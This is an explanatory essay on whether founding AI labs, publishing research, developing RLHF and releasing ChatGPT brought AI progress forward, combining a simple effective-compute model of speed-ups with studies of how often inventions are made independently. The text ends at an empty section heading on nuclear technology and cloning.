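# Could AI progress have been slowed? Early decisions, strong trends, and who brought the date forward

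## The question and the events behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) advanced very quickly between 2012 and 2026, and the people who study it disagree about how much of that speed came from a handful of decisions. Some think cheap computer chips, the text of the internet and steady growth in computing power would have produced systems like today's at about the same time, whoever took part. Others think a few people made those systems arrive months or years earlier by founding certain companies, funding experiments and releasing products. The question is awkward for people who regard advanced AI as dangerous, because some of the first researchers and donors to worry about it also helped build the companies that now lead the field.

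### Neural networks, chips and language models

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers it uses are called parameters, and the largest networks have many billions of them. Engineers set the parameters by training the network. They start with random values, run an example through the network, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and calculate which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. They make those changes and repeat the process with more examples.

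Training consists mostly of simple calculations that a machine can do at the same time. Chipmakers designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw video-game images, which also takes many small calculations at once, so the chip turned out to suit neural networks. The compute of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can improve a model by scaling, which means using more compute, data and parameters. They can also improve it through better algorithmic efficiency, which means using a newer method that needs less compute to reach the same performance.

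A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word across a vast body of text. With enough scale, such a model can also answer questions, translate and write computer code. But after this training alone, it tends to continue the user's text instead of answering. Developers therefore often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that this network scores highly.

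Several companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The definition is loose. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI, requires only that AGI match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive are called timelines. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI could be four years away or less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

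A counterfactual is what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. The speed-up from a decision is how much earlier a capability arrived than it would have without that decision. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If an equally good model would have appeared in March 2025 without a particular decision, the speed-up from that decision is two years. A decision that held progress back has a negative speed-up. Nobody can observe the counterfactual date, so every figure for a speed-up is an estimate.

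### Chronology

- 2010: Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Google bought it in 2014, as Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) recounts.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network that three researchers at the University of Toronto trained on two gaming GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. Fortune, summarising an interview with Hassabis, links the alliance between Musk and Altman to DeepMind's sale.
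- 2017: Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design on which large language models rest. In the same year researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early paper on RLHF.
- 2020: OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", formulas that relate a language model's performance to its parameters, data and compute. OpenAI then presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2.
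- 2021: Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.
- 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public, at the end of November.

Capabilities have kept growing exponentially since then, and developers have begun to use AI to speed up AI development, as *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* observed in March 2026. The leading companies now sell agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

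### The decisions in dispute

Much of the criticism comes from inside the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, donors and writers who think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Its technical branch, alignment research, tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Many members also belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, or to the "rationalist" community around the web forum LessWrong. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, gives a detailed version of the criticism in *What just happened?* (2026). He charges that alignment researchers did much of the work that pushed AI forward and justified it as safety work.

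Some of the money for the labs came from the same circles. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, listed early investments in DeepMind by Musk and by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. For Anthropic, Remmelt listed $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and investments by Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Habryka and Pace (2023), in *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*, wrote that they were closing a workspace for alignment researchers near San Francisco partly because they suspected that their community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of all three labs, and that a world without those labs would be better, though they were unsure of this. One angry reader estimated the resulting speed-up at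 about five years.

Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes a similar accusation from outside the movement, describing people who warn of extinction as some of the industry's biggest champions. Another reader of Habryka and Pace didn't dispute the speed-up but thought the pair's influence had been strongly positive. That reader had cut a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%.

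Critics also question decisions to publish AI research. Ngo thinks the scaling-laws paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible, but hesitates to condemn its publication because he generally favours scientific openness. He also accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold the paper back, then withdrew the accusation after further evidence emerged. In an interview with Axios (2025), Hassabis mentioned the publication of the transformer and of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and added, without apologising, "Clearly that makes progress go faster." Secrecy was at least possible, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, chose to keep its research private by default for fear of speeding AI up. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj recalls an older case, in which the physicist Leo Szilard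 at first withheld his findings on the nuclear chain reaction and urged colleagues to do the same.

RLHF began as a safety technique, and critics now say it helped make language models easy to sell. Ngo points out that at all three labs, people with the title of alignment researcher scaled up language models and then applied RLHF. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, has defended it, arguing that without it people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt afterwards. The head of Anthropic's scalable-oversight team, which studies how people can supervise very capable AI, replied to Ngo that researchers have to study a simple method like RLHF first to be able to tell whether a more elaborate one adds anything.

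The release of ChatGPT draws the widest criticism. Ngo ranks it among the most "acceleratory" events in the history of AI. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of an "arms race" among AI companies to the release. According to AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, the release probably pushed other companies to deploy their own systems, and Google launched its chatbot Bard within four months. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, calls the competition "a race to the bottom". In *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*, Hassabis says that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed "in the lab for longer", but he runs a competitor of OpenAI and is hardly a neutral witness. Ngo does not remember a safety case for the launch and supposes that the OpenAI team expected someone else to launch a chatbot soon anyway. Anthropic was already testing a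 first version of its own chatbot, Claude, in private but had not released it.

### The trend argument and the contingency argument

The trend argument is that AI progress followed from forces that no single actor could have redirected. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a bold version of this argument. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but cannot steer to a different end. It argues that each invention depends on earlier ones and tends to follow soon after them, which would explain why people so often make the same invention independently at about the same time. As evidence from AI, it estimates from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap fits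 the argument, but it would also appear if OpenAI had been unusually quick, so it cannot show how long the world would have waited without OpenAI. A participant in the discussion under Habryka and Pace made a more modest argument that, unless hardware progress stopped, computing would become cheap enough for somebody to try today's methods within a decade.

The contingency argument is that particular people and decisions changed the date enough to matter. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, told The Intercept (2026) that none of the current build-up was inevitable. In the book, Hao goes further, arguing that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's gift for raising money, could have produced giant language models and the race to build them. Ngo rejects that as too strong, because chips were getting cheaper whatever OpenAI did, but Ngo's recollections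 support a weaker version. Ngo recalls that around 2019 almost nobody at DeepMind believed that scaling existing methods might lead to AGI within several years, and that its senior scientists paid little attention to GPT-2. DeepMind made a serious push on language models only after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for one. If a well-funded lab whose declared purpose was AGI could overlook the approach, the technical means alone did not guarantee that someone would use it promptly. However, this is one person's account of one company, and other groups might have moved sooner.

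### Date, leadership and harm

The two arguments are more compatible than they sound, because someone can believe both that large language models were bound to appear by 2030 and that ChatGPT came three years early. Much of the remaining confusion comes from treating three separate questions as one.

Whether the decisions changed the date is a question of cause and effect. Good intentions don't affect the answer, and the answer alone doesn't determine whether anyone deserves praise or blame.

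The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could have changed who leads the field, and how carefully the leaders work, without changing the date. If other companies would have reached the same point in the same year without them, the founders caused no speed-up but still decided who controlled the technology. Defenders of the labs often have this in mind, and even Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. The value of such restraint depends on the competition. A reply to Ngo, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), describes the three labs' lead as fragile: in July 2024 a model that Meta had released for anyone to download stood one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a general index of AI capabilities. With rivals that close, a pause by the leaders would have gained little time, though the rivals may have been close partly because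 the leaders had shown them what worked.

Whether an earlier date was worse depends on one's judgement of AI. Barnett and colleagues, whose company works on automating jobs, want automation to go faster because they expect it to bring medical cures and great material wealth. People who fear a catastrophe would generally prefer more time to prepare, but some of them defend an early start because they also fear a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap, unused computing power that would make later progress sudden. According to Fisher and Severini, disagreements over whether AGI will transform society rest more on people's views of history and technological change than on technical facts, and better measurements of past progress would leave much of that disagreement in place. Ngo, who has a long list of complaints about the people who sped AI up, does not claim to know that the speed-up was bad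 for the world. Ngo objects that they did the opposite of what they set out to do and that hardly anyone held them to account for it.

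## How to estimate one actor's effect on the date

A speed-up is the difference between two dates, the second of which may still lie in the future:

*speed-up = arrival date without the actor − arrival date with the actor*

An estimate also has to specify the capability and the counterfactual. The same company might bring chatbots forward by two years and AGI by two months. "Without OpenAI" could mean that its founders never entered the field, or that they took jobs at Google and did some of the same work there. OpenAI's speed-up is probably smaller in the second case, so two people who seem to disagree about OpenAI may have different counterfactuals in mind.

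### Substitutes for the missing date

To estimate the arrival date without the actor, people rely on trend lines, replication times, testimony and models.

To use a trend line, a researcher fits a line to progress before a decision, extends it, and compares it with what happened next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 AI models on one scale of capability. It found that a line drawn at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Ho, Denain and colleagues think the likely cause was the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and which OpenAI introduced that month. The gap doesn't measure how much OpenAI sped up progress, because the line already includes OpenAI's earlier models and so doesn't describe a world without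 OpenAI. A smooth trend also doesn't prove that decisions were unimportant, since many such decisions may have produced the trend.

A replication time is how long a rival took to match a result. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. That puts the tenth model roughly four months behind the leader. Replication times tend to understate how long rivals would have needed alone, because rivals know that the result is possible and can often read the leader's papers or hire its staff. They can also overstate the time needed, if a rival who was nearly finished lost interest once the leader had finished first.

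Testimony can reveal what rivals were planning, which the public record rarely does. For example, Ngo recalls that DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-2. But memory is fallible, and many witnesses have reputations or shares to protect.

A model calculates the missing date from stated assumptions. It can easily be wrong, but it shows which assumption a conclusion depends on.

### A simple model

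Suppose a capability arrives when effective compute reaches some threshold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer can double it with twice the compute or with a method that needs half as much. Open Philanthropy used this measure in a report to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%.

Threshold forecasts are older than that report. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces them to researchers who compared computers with the human brain in operations per second. Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra added algorithmic progress to the method and reached a median of 2050. The 2025 model sets its threshold by extrapolating performance on coding tasks.

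For a speed-up, the height of the threshold turns out not to matter. Let effective compute grow at a constant yearly log rate *g*, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies each year. An actor then multiplies effective compute once by a factor *k* and leaves the growth rate alone. Effective compute reaches the threshold earlier by exactly the time that ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same factor:

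*shift in years = ln k ÷ g*

Past growth rates give a rough estimate of *g*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year and that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, though it disputes the second figure. Spread evenly over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying 4.1 by 2.5 gives growth of about 10 times a year, so *g* is about 2.3.

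At that rate, 5% more effective compute brings the date forward by about 8 days, doubling it by three and a half months, and a tenfold increase by about one year. Because the effect is logarithmic, large speed-ups require very large increases in compute. A speed-up of five years, as an angry reader of Habryka and Pace suggested, would require a one-off increase of about 100,000-fold.

The formula should use the leading training run's effective compute rather than the world's total, because the largest and most efficient run crosses the threshold first. A small lab could therefore add 5% to the world's total without changing the date. If the leading lab disappeared and the runner-up had half as much effective compute, the threshold would be crossed three and a half months later, even if the leader had only a small share of the world's total.

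Newer growth rates change these figures moderately. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, giving priority to one that covers the compute needed to run a model, and gets 2.5.

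| Yearly growth of compute and algorithms | 5% more | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× and 2.5× | 8 days | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 5× and 2.5× | 7 days | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| 5× and 6× | 5 days | 2.4 months | 8 months |
| 5× and 1× (no algorithmic progress) | 11 days | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 5× and 50× | 3 days | 1.5 months | 5 months |

Even across this very wide range, a 5% increase moves the date by days, and a tenfold increase moves it by five to eighteen months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, close to the rate in the worked example.

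If the growth rate changes over time, the relevant rate is the one shortly before the threshold. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, but Epoch AI's own index rose faster after September 2024 too. If effective compute was growing twice as fast, a lead worth a year under the old trend would be worth six months under the new one.

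### Changes in level and changes in growth

The formula covers a one-off change in level. An actor who changes the growth rate has an effect that builds up.

Suppose compute had only doubled each year for five years, instead of growing 4.1-fold, while algorithms improved as before. Compute would have ended up about 36 times smaller, since (4.1 ÷ 2)⁵ is about 36. Effective compute would be growing fivefold a year, and at that pace closing the gap would take about 2.2 more years. If growth returned to its old rate after the five years, the delay would be about a year and a half. If the slow growth continued, a capability originally due ten years after the slowdown began would arrive about four and a half years late. A one-time change in the level of compute shifts the dates of near and distant capabilities equally, but a lasting change in growth shifts distant ones more.

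Many disputes about the labs come from this difference. Someone who thinks an early donation only bought one company a few more chips will calculate a speed-up of days or weeks, and may reasonably conclude that the donor hardly mattered. Someone who thinks the same company persuaded the rest of the industry to spend more each year will calculate a speed-up of years. They can agree on every growth rate in the table and still disagree about whether the company's example changed what others did, which can't be settled with a formula.

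A temporary burst of growth is an intermediate case, because it leaves a permanent change in level. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the releases had caused all of the extra growth for one year, and training compute had risen in proportion, the burst would have brought the date forward by about four and a half months. That probably overstates the releases' effect, because Nvidia's much better H100 chip became available in the same period.

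### Where the model breaks down

**An actor's spending doesn't directly measure how much compute it adds.** Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5 times a year while training compute rises 5 times. Better chips account for most of the difference. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, so roughly a quarter of the log growth in compute would have happened even with flat budgets. When chips are scarce, a lab's extra money may only take them away from another lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. Concentrating chips in one lab can bring the largest training run forward without increasing the world's supply.

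**Compute and algorithms affect each other.** In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older type of network grew with the amount of compute, so a developer with less compute would have gained less from it. Researchers also need compute to test new methods, so slower growth in compute should also slow progress in algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much this could matter. Their model has algorithmic efficiency *A* and experimental compute *E*, the compute that researchers use to test ideas:

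*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. After a period of adjustment, the log growth rate of *A* settles at *λ/β* times that of *E*. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast, so overall progress is half as fast. In the five-year example above, the log growth rate at 2 times a year is almost exactly half the rate at 4.1 times a year. Including this link between compute and algorithms raises the delay from 2.2 years to about five.

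The three authors applied their model to the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress toward it happens at the slower pace.

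These forecasts cover one company and assume that experimental compute is the main limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction of their model on two families of language models. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as expected, but they did not consider the evidence decisive. Their model also excludes the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and keep speeding it up without more compute. Tadepalli's model includes that possibility, and it occurs in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against treating that figure as a probability. If such an acceleration did occur, slower growth in compute would cause a shorter delay than Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

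**Some steps have to happen in order.** A lab cannot train a model in a data center until the data center is built. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait at each scale of investment. A lab can rent a modest number of GPUs almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

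This can make the simple formula wrong in either direction. Doubling a budget six months before a data center opens may achieve nothing. Ordering the building a year earlier could bring the result forward by almost a year with no extra spending. Some waits are also shorter than they look. For example, Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

An actor who relieves a shortage has a large effect only while that shortage is what holds progress back, and the main shortage changes over time. In the years after GPT-2, it may have been a shortage of people willing to pay for a much larger model. By 2026 electricity had become a major constraint. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that a data center's returns depend more on how soon it can be connected to power than on energy costs or tax incentives. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth in training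 compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could compensate with more chips, but once the top labs hold most of the world's supply, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make new ones. A donation or research result that saved a year in 2019 might therefore save very little in 2026, when a new power station might save much more than it would have in 2019.

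### The start of serious work and the arrival of AGI

An actor can shift the start of serious work by more than it shifts the date of AGI, because some inputs improve even while nobody is using them. Suppose that without OpenAI, companies had begun to train very large language models three years later. If chips improved by 49% a year over that time, the same budget would buy about 3.3 times as much compute. If training compute then grew tenfold a year, that head start would recover about six months, so AGI would arrive two and a half years late instead of three. If the companies also started with ten times the budget, they would recover another year, leaving a delay of about eighteen months.

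How much of the lost time they could recover depends on what limits progress. If the price of compute were the only constraint, AGI would arrive when chips became cheap enough, and the late start would not change the date. But if AGI needed a long series of discoveries, each depending on experience with the one before, nearly all of the three-year delay would remain. The actual delay would probably be somewhere in between, since researchers need both cheap compute and time to learn how to use it.

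The arrival dates of large language models and AGI also matter for different reasons. In the version with an eighteen-month delay, OpenAI would have brought AGI forward by eighteen months, but it would also have added eighteen months to the time people have to study large language models before AGI. Christiano's defence of RLHF, that progress without it would have been slower at first and more abrupt later, depends on extra study time of this kind. The defence is stronger if safety researchers learn much more from working systems than they could have learned without them. If they could have used the earlier years almost as well, losing eighteen months matters more.

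## Independent invention and the claim that technology follows a fixed order

An estimate of how much someone sped up AI depends on what other people would have done without them. Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now chooses. If the dates were fixed as well as the order, nobody who founded or funded an AI lab could have brought AI forward by much. There is good evidence that major inventions tend to arrive eventually, but much weaker evidence that they arrive at a fixed time.

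### The fixed-order thesis

The argument for a fixed order starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or an electric light before they could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues describe these dependencies as a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design.

People who claim that technology follows a fixed order mainly cite simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

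Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency and a tax bureaucracy.

Their last premise is that governments can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, but fail when it offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else provides. They expect AI to offer such advantages, because a machine could in principle do any task. To show how promptly AI advances follow their preconditions, they point out that enough compute for GPT-4 became available around 2020 and the model was trained two years later.

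Dependencies only partly determine the order of inventions. Lenses have to come before telescopes and generators before electric lights, but those two rules allow six orders for the four inventions. In *Technocalvinism*, an October 2025 reply, Luke Drago similarly objects that people at a given level of technology can choose what to work on, and that nobody needs bigger arrows before building bigger shields. A fixed order therefore requires incentives strong enough to lead everyone to the same next step. If such incentives exist, people should often make the same discovery at the same time.

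### How often people make the same discovery

Sociologists call inventions made independently by more than one person "multiples". In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, and Heleo quotes them as saying that further research could extend the list considerably. They thought of inventions as combinations of earlier ones, and suggested that "given the railroad and electric motors", the electric railroad was inevitable (quoted in Kelly 2010).

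The sociologist Robert Merton, who had about 260 cases by 1961, went further. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. One piece of evidence was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that other scientists later made again. His example supports the view that discoveries are eventually repeated, but it also shows that this can take decades. Cavendish found what is now Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

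A list of multiples can't give a rate, because it omits the discoveries that only one person made. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed studies that start from a whole population of discoveries and count the multiples within it:

- Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists in 1966. Some 63% said that a rival had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance per project was about 2.5%.
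- Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins. These researchers deposit their results in a confidential database before publication, which reveals rivals who finish second. About 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent team.
- Deryc Painter and colleagues tracked new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. Of 3,488 terms that lasted, 5.6% entered through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high a figure for independent discovery, since one author may have written several of the papers.
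- Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, and the patent office held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the successful applications from a comparable period.

Clancy also used rejected patent applications to estimate that at most 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over a later decade, but put little weight on the figure.

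Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, found far higher rates among famous inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he took about 190 inventions from Wikipedia's timeline for 1800 to 1970 and searched the history of each for rivals who seemed to have worked independently. In 105 cases (55%), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases (38%), someone else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The rates varied little by decade or by type of invention.

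Differences in the importance of the discoveries probably explain much of the gap between 3% and 55%. People compete for valuable discoveries, and Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Potter's definition of a multiple also allows long gaps between inventions. The transistor counts because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, although Bell Labs filed its own patent 22 years later and Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working device with the materials available.

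Citation records offer a way to search for multiples without relying on historians. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, represented each paper by two vectors, or lists of numbers. A "past" vector describes the work that the paper drew on, and a "future" vector describes the work that later drew on it. To set the numbers, the researchers followed random chains of citations back through the literature and trained a model to predict which papers would appear in each chain. A large angle between a paper's two vectors suggests that it made earlier work less relevant:

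*disruptiveness = 1 − cosine of the angle between the future and past vectors*

Two papers that make the same discovery should have nearly the same future vector, because later scientists use them in the same way. Kim and colleagues searched 332,518 physics papers for closest neighbours published in the same year and found 18,417 pairs. They then checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. That leaves 34 independent cases out of 80, or 43%. Because the method had already selected these papers as candidates, this does not mean that 43% of important physics discoveries were made independently more than once.

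The new method does show how the older standard disruption index could miss twin discoveries. The index lowers a paper's score when later work cites both the paper and its sources. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass cited a rival paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, and that one citation moved it from the top 1.3% of the index to the bottom 0.1%.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, applied that older index to 12,564 influential papers. They counted papers as multiples if the papers had displaced the same earlier work, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. But displacing the same work is weak evidence of independence. They credit the double helix of DNA, for example, both to James Watson and Francis Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, although Watson and Crick had relied on X-ray data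 from Franklin's laboratory.

Li and colleagues found that a few discoveries had many independent discoverers. Such large groups would be very rare if scientists came upon every idea independently and at the same average rate, because the number of discoverers per idea would then follow a Poisson distribution. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular idea, such as training a much larger language model.

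### From shared discoveries to dates

For a speed-up, the useful quantity is how long the world would have waited for the next discoverer. Suppose the chance that someone else makes a discovery in any given year is *p* and never changes. The chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Clancy used this formula for a wait of twenty years, and it also gives the median wait:

| Chance of discovery each year | Nobody after 2 years | Nobody after 20 years | Median wait |
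|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 94% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 81% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 49% | 0.1% | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 25% | Almost 0% | 1 year |

If the chance of someone else making the same discovery is 2% or 3% a year, a typical scientific paper would more likely than not have no replacement within two decades. For important ideas, Clancy assumes an illustrative 10% a year, which lowers the chance of a twenty-year wait to 12%. He concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge have plenty of backup discoverers, but minor ones do not.

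But even at a 10% chance per year, the median wait is more than six years, which is longer than nearly anyone's estimate of how far a single AI lab brought the date forward. An idea can be very likely to arrive within twenty years, and when it arrives can still depend heavily on one group. We can be confident that a lab made only a few months' difference only if we think somebody else was already close to doing the same thing.

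The constant rate is the weakest assumption here. As chips became cheaper, more groups could afford to try large neural networks, so the chance of discovery probably rose each year. If that chance had started at 10% and doubled annually, discovery within three years would have been more likely than not.

People also have to recognise an idea as promising before they compete for it. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those that look important only afterwards. Scaling up language models may have been one, since Ngo recalls that DeepMind's senior scientists paid little attention to GPT-2. Potter doubts that such ideas are so fragile, because multiples are common on the list of famous inventions even though it includes some whose value became clear late, such as electrical induction. He considers this weak evidence, since he did not count early-recognised and late-recognised inventions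 separately. The many rival chatbots of 2023 can't settle the question for AI, because their makers had already seen ChatGPT succeed.

Merton himself attached conditions to the word "inevitable". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many researchers a problem needs before a solution becomes likely within a given time. If funders supported only one team, or very few, he wrote, the discovery might no longer be inevitable, "at least during a given interval". That condition may well have applied in 2019, when few groups had both the money and the inclination to train very large language models.

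Merton also thought that other people would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a number of them, each contributing a part. Losing one unusually effective lab could likewise delay progress, even if someone else could have done each piece of its work.

Potter tried to exclude plain copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But even independent inventors usually build on the same earlier work. Bell and Gray, for example, both came to the telephone through work on the telegraph. Gray would probably have produced a telephone at about the same time if Bell had dropped out in 1875, but if the telegraph had come ten years later, both men might have been ten years late.

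So when two people independently invent the same thing within months of each other, that is good evidence about what would have happened without one of them, but almost no evidence about what would have happened if the whole field had started later. If OpenAI had vanished in 2022, a rival could perhaps have released a similar chatbot within the year. But if OpenAI had never existed, that rival might not have been in the same position, because OpenAI may have drawn it into the race. Whether the transformer had near-equivalents is a narrower question that depends on what other researchers were building in 2017.

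### Societies and scientists kept apart

Societies that were isolated from each other could not have shared ideas, yet they developed strikingly similar technologies. The dates varied much more, and writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. The comparison therefore supports the claim that technology develops in a common direction, but not on a common timetable.

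Drago also disputes that technology develops in a common direction. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago finds this unconvincing, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows or carts, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs.

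This is a fair objection to the claim that certain technologies must appear at a given stage. Drago also suggests that Mesoamericans chose to do without the wheel, which is less clear. A cart without a strong animal to pull it may not have been much use on most of their terrain, in which case incentives still explain the outcome. Drago's other examples concern dates more directly. Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and by his account nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century.

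Modern wars provide a test with better records. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, according to research that Clancy describes. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike every year until the war ended. If each step in science led to one obvious next step, the separated groups should have kept producing much the same work.

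The Cold War lasted longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned, as contact resumed, that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. Yet the collapse of the Soviet Union had no obvious dramatic effect on the quality of American mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have crossed the border, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

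### Nuclear technology, cloning and other restrictions

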